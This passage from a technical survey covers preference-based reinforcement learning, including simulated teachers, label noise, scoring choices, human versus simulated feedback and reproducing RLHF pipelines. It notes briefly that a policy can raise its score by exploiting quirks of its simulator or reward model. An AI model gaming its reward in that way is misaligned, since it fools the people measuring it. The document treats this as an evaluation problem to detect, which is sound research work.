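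The noisy teacher has no such adjustment. With κ = 1, it is wrong less than 1% of the time when the clips' totals differ by 5, but 38% of the time when they differ by 0.5. The same setting can therefore make the teacher almost perfect on a task with large rewards and very unreliable on one with small rewards. Reporting the share of wrong answers avoids this problem. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), which adapts B-Pref's noise scheme to good-or-bad feedback, reports that its two noise levels change 16% and 28% of labels.

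### Scores and failed runs

B-Pref uses the success rate on the robot arm tasks. On the walking tasks, it divides a policy's return, measured with the true reward, by the return of a policy trained on the true reward. The choice of divisor matters when two methods use different optimisers. Suppose PPO gets a return of 500 when trained on the true reward and 450 when trained on learned rewards, while SAC gets 900 and 720. Dividing each method's return by its own optimiser's true-reward result gives 0.90 for PPO and 0.80 for SAC, although SAC's policy is far better. Dividing both by 900 gives 0.50 and 0.80. The first calculation measures how much return a method loses by learning the reward, and the second compares the final policies.

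B-Pref reports the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of ten runs, which makes rankings more stable but can hide failures. Suppose eight runs score between 0.80 and 0.95 and two collapse to 0.02 and 0.05. The ordinary mean would be about 0.70, but dropping the two highest and two lowest runs gives about 0.85, the same as if the two failed runs had scored 0.80. A team that can do only one or two runs needs to know about the one-in-five chance of failure, so a comparison should also show the individual runs or the number that failed. B-Pref's supplement includes ordinary means, medians and learning curves.

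### Robustness to wrong labels

PEBBLE and PrefPPO often did badly with the mistaken and noisy teachers, though Lee and colleagues show the size of the drop only in plots. Earlier work had mostly used perfect teachers, but methods that perform equally well with perfect labels could differ greatly in how they cope with errors.

A perfect teacher isn't always the best one. On Quadruped, the skipping and indifferent teachers led to better policies than the perfect teacher, which has to choose one clip even when the two are almost equal.

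Lee and colleagues tried to make PEBBLE more robust by smoothing the labels, so that the reward model trains towards a probability of 0.95 instead of 1. This barely helped on Walker with 500 queries to the mistaken teacher. That result is weak evidence against the error term described earlier, because the error term discounts suspicious answers much more than smoothing does. If the reward model scores A ten points above B and the teacher picks B, a smoothed label still pushes the two scores towards each other with a strength of about 0.95, compared with about 0.0008 under the error term.

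Changing one setting at a time makes it easy to see which kind of error hurts a method, but real people make several kinds at once, and some of their errors are consistent biases. Query budgets can also be unrealistic. PEBBLE's settings for the robot arm tasks allow up to 20,000 queries, which would take a person 17 to 28 hours at three to five seconds each.

### One simulator for labels and scores

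B-Pref uses the true reward both to generate the teacher's answers and to score the policy. This is a reasonable way to test how well a method recovers a known goal, but it is less suitable for predicting what people would prefer. In Wang, Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a simulated cheetah learned to hop on its back leg when trained on the simulated teacher's labels, and to run on two legs when trained on the language models' labels. The hopping policy did slightly better by the true reward, but many people would probably prefer the running one.

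Asghari and colleagues' experiments are circular in the same way. Their simulated teacher, a reward model that learned from real human feedback, also calculates the final win rates. Its scores reflect what people value plus some quirks of its own, and a policy can improve its win rate by learning either. In an invented example, two methods produce these gains:

| | Gain in what people value | Gain from the simulator's quirks | Gain in the simulator's score |
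|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Method 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The simulator ranks method 2 first and people would rank method 1 first.

Asghari and colleagues reasonably defend this design by arguing that the simulator is much larger than the policy, so its choices are complex enough to make the results more likely to carry over to people. The ranking of their four methods may well hold. The tenfold reduction in labels is less certain, because it depends on how many labels each method needs to score well with this particular simulator.

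The win rates are also hard to compare with those in other papers because Asghari and colleagues average the simulator's predicted probabilities instead of counting wins. If the new policy's response scored higher on every prompt, doubling the simulator's rewards would raise the win rate without changing any response.

The remedy is to score the policies with something other than the source of the labels, as Melikidze and colleagues do with their four benchmarks. Human evaluation of the final policies is also affordable. At the prices given earlier, 500 human comparisons would cost about $700, far less than labelling 200,000 training pairs.

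### Simulated and human answers

Tests with human participants are less common than they should be. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024 on preference-based reinforcement learning, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with people other than the authors.

Recent tests in robotics mostly find a small average gap in scores between training on simulated answers and training on human ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport* trained the same method with both on seven datasets, and its average scores were 78.6 with simulated answers and 75.5 with human ones. But on one walking dataset, the score was 108.1 with simulated answers and 90.8 with human ones, a gap well beyond the variation between runs. Two of the simulated scores are identical down to their standard deviations, so one may be a copying error.

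A small average drop for one method doesn't show that rankings will hold, because its rivals may lose more or less. Kharyal and colleagues' study gives better evidence. Eight participants each gave 100 ratings on one or both of two tasks. R4 did almost as well with their ratings as with simulated ones, and it still beat the older rating method on both tasks. The participants rated quite differently from the simulated teacher, though, using between 4 and 12 rating levels and often giving different ratings to clips with similar true rewards.

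Human labels can even be better than simulated ones. In Yuan, Hao and colleagues' experiments on the Atari game Breakout, policies scored 3.0 when trained with simulated labels, 33.5 with crowd labels and 79.9 with the real game score. On Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the two kinds of label gave nearly the same results. These crowd workers had more help than most, with five worked examples for each task. The researchers also discarded labels that fell short on a set of questions with expert answers. On one driving task, these measures raised agreement with experts to 98%.

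The design of a human study can affect its results. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) compares its method with PEBBLE on a window-opening task, using 400 queries answered by five volunteers. The interface showed the volunteers each clip's total reward as a reference, which probably made their answers more like a simulated teacher's. They also had to avoid ties.

For language models, the evidence is mixed. *EIBench* (2026) uses simulated users to rank chatbots on how well they handle emotional conversations. Rankings from two simulators, built on models from different families, had a correlation of 0.93 with each other but only 0.82 and 0.70 with a ranking by human annotators. The annotators seemed to care more than the simulators about how a chatbot positioned itself in the conversation, and several disliked one model's habit of including its inner monologue in replies. A second simulator is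 therefore a useful check, but it can't replace human annotators.

*RLHS* (2025) reports perfect agreement between a simulated shopper and people, but on only ten scenarios. A simulator that agreed with people 75% of the time would still match all ten about 6% of the time. Each human answer was also the majority view of 30 participants, which is much more consistent than the single answers in most preference datasets.

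The choice of simulator also matters. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that, on 909 conversations rated by people, simulators trained for the purpose matched the ratings better than language models given only instructions. Melikidze and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators 62.7% of the time on AlpacaEval 2. Perfect agreement isn't possible because people also disagree with one another, but the judge's labels clearly differ from those people would give.

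None of these studies compares query selection rules using human answers, which is the most important test of claims about saving labels. A team could run several rules with a simulated teacher, then repeat the best one and random selection with people on a smaller budget. If the two rank differently with people, the simulated result is a poor guide to which rule to use.

### A checklist for published comparisons

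1. What differs between the two pipelines? If more than one part does, the result ranks the pipelines and can't credit a single part.
2. Where did the shared settings come from? Defaults that one method's developers chose may favour that method.
3. Does the ranking hold with a second optimiser or reward model? Without such a test, it applies only to the combination in the paper.
4. Do the label budgets represent equal human time? They should include any labels behind a pretrained reward model and any expert examples.
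5. Did the baseline get as many tuning trials as the new method, and did the researchers choose settings on different data from the final test?
6. Does the curve cover the number of labels you can afford? Treat any saving outside the tested range as a forecast.
7. Is the gap larger than the variation between repeated runs of the whole pipeline? Look for failed runs and for a single task that decides the average.
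8. Did the researchers measure accuracy on randomly chosen pairs, and did they train a new model on the selected data or only evaluate the one that selected it?
9. Did the source of the labels also produce the final score? If so, look for a benchmark or judge that had no part in training.
10. Did people other than the authors answer queries or judge the final policies, and could they see the true reward while doing so?

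## Making a result reproducible

A fair comparison is of little use to a team that can't get the same numbers. Reproducing a preference-learning result means rebuilding every module and matching settings that the original team didn't think to report. Modular code makes some of this work easier and some harder.

### What shared code gives and hides

*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) tracks seven open-source frameworks for reinforcement learning on language models, including verl, TRL and OpenRLHF. Other popular tools reuse their training code. For example, Unsloth and ms-swift build their reinforcement learning trainers on TRL, and rLLM trains through verl. Two teams using different tools may therefore run the same implementation, which makes their results easier to compare. But a bug in the shared code could affect both teams' results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement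 between independent implementations.

Modules also make changes easier to inspect. If a new selection rule sits in one file, a reader can see how it differs from the old one. Saved outputs help even more, because another team can repeat a single stage. For example, anyone can train a policy on Melikidze and colleagues' datasets without generating or rating the responses again.

A drawback of modular pipelines is that each module has defaults that papers rarely report. According to *Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting standard for agent research, some defaults differ without warning between TRL, verl and OpenRLHF, and TRL alone offers five incompatible variants of GRPO in one configuration file, so two papers that both report using GRPO may have used different algorithms.

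Even a precise algorithm name can mislead. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) train software agents with an algorithm they call RLOO, but their settings also divide by the standard deviation for each prompt, which is normally what separates GRPO from RLOO. Readers can spot this only because the researchers published all their settings.

Nobody can test every combination of modules either, so a framework's developers will have trained only a few of the pipelines it allows.

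### Reproducing OpenAI's early systems

The best-documented reproductions are of OpenAI's early work on language models. The ICLR blog post *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* rebuilt the 2019 system of Ziegler and colleagues and got nearly identical learning curves on the writing-style tasks. Parts of OpenAI's original datasets had been lost or corrupted, so the reproduction used similar ones. It left out summarisation because training was brittle and a run took almost four days, costing about $3,000 at the rental price quoted in the post.

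Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, then reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds for each size and the same learning rate at every stage. Win rates rose with model size, as OpenAI had found. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

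They list 25 implementation details, some of which they had to infer from OpenAI's code. These are among the most important for anyone building a similar pipeline:

| Detail | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use different tokens for padding and for the end of a response | With one token for both, training ignores the end marker and the policy may never learn to stop | Reasoning |
| Turn off dropout | With it on, the same response gets a different probability each time, which corrupts the KL penalty and PPO's ratio | Reasoning |
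| Draw the reward head's starting weights as in OpenAI's code | The formula in OpenAI's paper has a typo that makes them about 64 times smaller for an embedding of 4,096 numbers | Paper compared with code |
| Pad prompts on the left or the right | Changes the average reward by about 0.0005 | Measured |
| Divide rewards by their standard deviation in each batch | Shorter summaries and a lower win rate, but similar quality at equal length | Ablation |

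The study ablates only the last of the PPO-specific details, so it shows that the whole set works together but not the relative importance of most of them.

The reward model's score is meaningful only at the end marker, so a response without one gets a fixed score of −1. Whether this works as a penalty depends on the reward model's zero point. Huang and colleagues first shift the scores so that human summaries average zero, which makes −1 a mild penalty. If a reward model gave typical responses −5, the same score would reward the policy for never finishing. Even after the shift, two of the published sample summaries from the supervised model scored below −1, at −3.4 and −4.0, although the trained policies did learn to stop.

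Accuracy also depended on the test data. The smallest reward model was 50.8% accurate on one batch of human comparisons and 77.1% on another, while the three model sizes' average accuracies ranged only from 62.8% to 68.9%. A team that tested on different batches could easily conclude it had failed to reproduce the result.

### One algorithm in several implementations

Work on games and simulated robots had already shown how much the code can matter. *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* (Engstrom et al., 2020) found that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO, the older algorithm it replaced, came from optimisations that appeared only in the code or as minor details in the paper. OpenAI also revised its official PPO code several times. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) points out that these revisions could produce different results, so "the official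 implementation" is not specific enough.

*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) tested whether implementations of the same algorithm behave alike by running several versions of PPO and of DQN, another standard algorithm. They did not, and even the high-performing versions of PPO differed significantly in nine games. When the researchers replicated an earlier study, switching implementations was enough to reverse its conclusion. These experiments used ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward. A preference pipeline adds a learned reward model, whose implementation can vary too.

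Some differences come from the underlying libraries. Adam, the standard method for updating a network's weights, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant ε. PyTorch and TensorFlow add ε at different points in the calculation. With the usual Adam settings, this makes TensorFlow's ε effectively about 32 times larger than PyTorch's on the first step. If ε is 0.00001, as in Huang and colleagues' work, and the gradient is also 0.00001, PyTorch would take half of a full step and TensorFlow about 3% of one. After 1,000 steps, TensorFlow's effective ε is only about 1.3 times larger, but an early burst of large updates can move the policy away from its reference before the KL penalty has much effect.

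Other differences are harmless at realistic sizes. By default, one library's variance function divides by n − 1 and the other's by n. For nine rewards in the ICLR Blogposts example, this gives variances of 0.0750 and 0.0667. For 512 rewards, the variances would differ by only 0.2%.

### Software that changes underneath

A change in a dependency can also stop a result from reproducing, even if the pipeline's own code stays the same. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a case from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them. With the same two models, the acceptance rate fell from about 28.3% to 0.05% under a later version of SGLang, the program that generated the text, and the software gave no error.

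Verma had not kept all the original launch settings, so the version change may not be the whole cause. Verma calls the case a warning rather than a clean experiment. Correct speculative decoding does not change the distribution of the text, so a low acceptance rate would slow training without making the policy worse.

Other silent failures do affect training. *Rollout Cards* collects bug reports from several frameworks:

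- In OpenRLHF, reward curves diverged between versions 0.8.1 and 0.8.3 of the text generator vLLM, even with the same seed.
- In verl, the generation engine returned empty strings and training carried on.
- Also in verl, the trainer inserted an empty reasoning block into each of the model's turns, which the generation engine had never seen. In a conversation of about 40,000 tokens, this shifted the trainer's record of which tokens the model had written by tens of tokens.

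*MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in training on Huawei's processors, small inconsistencies in numerical precision or weight copying may show up only after a long time, as a stalled reward or a rising KL divergence. Finding the cause then requires another long run.

To reduce the hardware and time that run needs, they build a small proxy of the large model. The method works for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks. The proxy keeps only a representative sample of those subnetworks. For DeepSeek-V3.2, this cut the hardware from 512 processors to 64 and the time per step from 50 minutes to 12. A fault that takes 300 steps to appear would then show up in 60 hours instead of about 250.

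They tested the idea by introducing two faults in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. One reduced the precision of the probabilities during generation, and the other switched off policy updates. The proxy showed the same symptoms as the full model, though not the same magnitudes. The proxy is much less capable, scoring 48.0% on school maths against the full model's 93.5%, and Wang and colleagues note that simply shrinking a model doesn't preserve the conditions for overoptimisation. A proxy is therefore better suited to finding software faults than to checking whether a policy exploits its reward model.

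### Variation between runs

A reproduction can fail even when nobody has made a mistake, because two runs with identical settings can end differently. Two of Huang and colleagues' four runs with the 1-billion-parameter model drifted 50 and 85 nats from the supervised policy. These two earned a higher training reward than the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries ran sentences together without spaces. Someone who ran only one seed would have had an even chance of concluding that the method fails at this size.

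Larger models and steadier rewards can give more consistent results. Raoof and colleagues compared three nearly identical runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent. Their average scores differed by up to 1.6 points on the main benchmarks and 2.0 points on unfamiliar ones, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.0. One run used a different learning rate, and the runs stopped at different steps.

Much of that spread probably comes from the evaluation. One unchanged model's scores differed between two test runs by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 points on one with only 50 tasks. These agents also trained on pass-or-fail tests, so the figures don't include the variation that labels and a reward model add in a preference pipeline.

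A conclusion drawn from a small test set can reverse when the evaluation is repeated. Verma first found that training in a 16-bit number format beat a 4-bit one by 6.7 points on a 30-question maths competition test, a difference of two questions. Over four evaluation seeds, the 4-bit model was ahead by 2.5 points, which was also within the noise.

### Levels of disclosure

With ActiveUltraFeedback's public code and data, another team can check the published numbers and rerun one stage with a different optimiser or judge. Asghari and colleagues didn't set out to make their results reproducible, but they publish the update equations, the sizes of the uncertainty heads and the batch sizes. Another team could use these to build a similar system and test whether active selection still helps. A smaller gain could mean that the original estimate was too high or that the new system lacks an unpublished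 detail, such as the value of the constant that prevents training from collapsing.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with noisy rewards, releases the score for every seed, the configuration of each run and scripts that rebuild the tables from the training logs. Readers can use these to check the arithmetic and look for selective reporting, and so rule out many errors without training a model. The paper also states that the release doesn't prove every past run can be repeated exactly.

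Public code doesn't guarantee reproducibility if it depends on software that no longer installs. Verma could no longer use one compression method after its developers stopped maintaining the library.

### A record for each module

Verma recommends attaching a short file to every trained model and every reported number, with each entry guarding against a failure that has actually happened. For preference learning, it makes sense to keep one entry per module:

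| Module | What to record |
|---|---|
| Candidate generator | Model version, generation software and number format, temperature, length limit, seeds, and the responses themselves |
| Query selection rule | Code version, settings tried as well as the one chosen, pool size, seed, and the selected pairs with their scores |
| Source of feedback | For people, the instructions, interface and rule for ties. For a judge, the model version, full prompt, order of the responses and raw answers |
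| Preference store | Filters, order of the data, and the split between training and test pairs |
| Reward model | Starting model, settings, seed, template, tokeniser, and the mean and spread of its scores on a fixed set of responses |
| Policy optimiser | Code version, every setting including defaults, how the loss averages over tokens, and how the KL penalty is calculated |
| Schedule | Labels and training steps in each round, the launch command, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint |
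| Evaluator | Script version, prompts, template, sampling settings, raw outputs, and the results of every seed, including failures |

The file should also list the exact version of each software package. For templates and tokenisers, Verma stores a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character does. The template's hash should come from the filled-in text, because two programs can fill in the same template differently.

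### Where to look first

When a reproduction misses the published number, the cheapest checks can rule out whole modules before anyone trains again.

1. **Compare the gap with the published variation between runs.** If it is no larger, there may be nothing to explain. If it is, compare the two records line by line.
2. **Read twenty raw responses.** Empty strings, missing endings and words without spaces are obvious to a person and can be invisible in an average reward.
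3. **Evaluate the starting model.** In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Qwen3 scored below its developers' published figure before any training, because the evaluation protocol was different. A gap at this stage comes from the evaluator, the template or the model files. If the original team released its trained model, test that next.
4. **Check that the modules agree on the same text.** The generation engine and the trainer should produce the same tokens and nearly the same probabilities. Before the first update, PPO's ratio should be 1 and the KL divergence from the starting policy should be 0. This test would catch an active dropout layer, and also some speed-ups. Verma found that storing the generation engine's cache in 8-bit numbers changed its most likely next token about 40% of the time.
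5. **Score a fixed set of responses with both reward models.** A different mean points to the zero point and any constants that depend on it. A different spread points to the KL coefficient.
6. **Rerun one stage on the original team's saved data.** Training the new policy against the original reward model shows which side of the pipeline contains the problem. If the result now matches, the fault lies in the labels or the reward model. If it doesn't, it lies in the optimiser or the evaluator.
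7. **Reinstall the original software versions and repeat a short run.** If the gap closes, restoring the new versions one package at a time will identify the cause.
8. **Repeat the full run with more seeds.** This costs the most, so it should come last unless the first check already suggested that the gap was noise.
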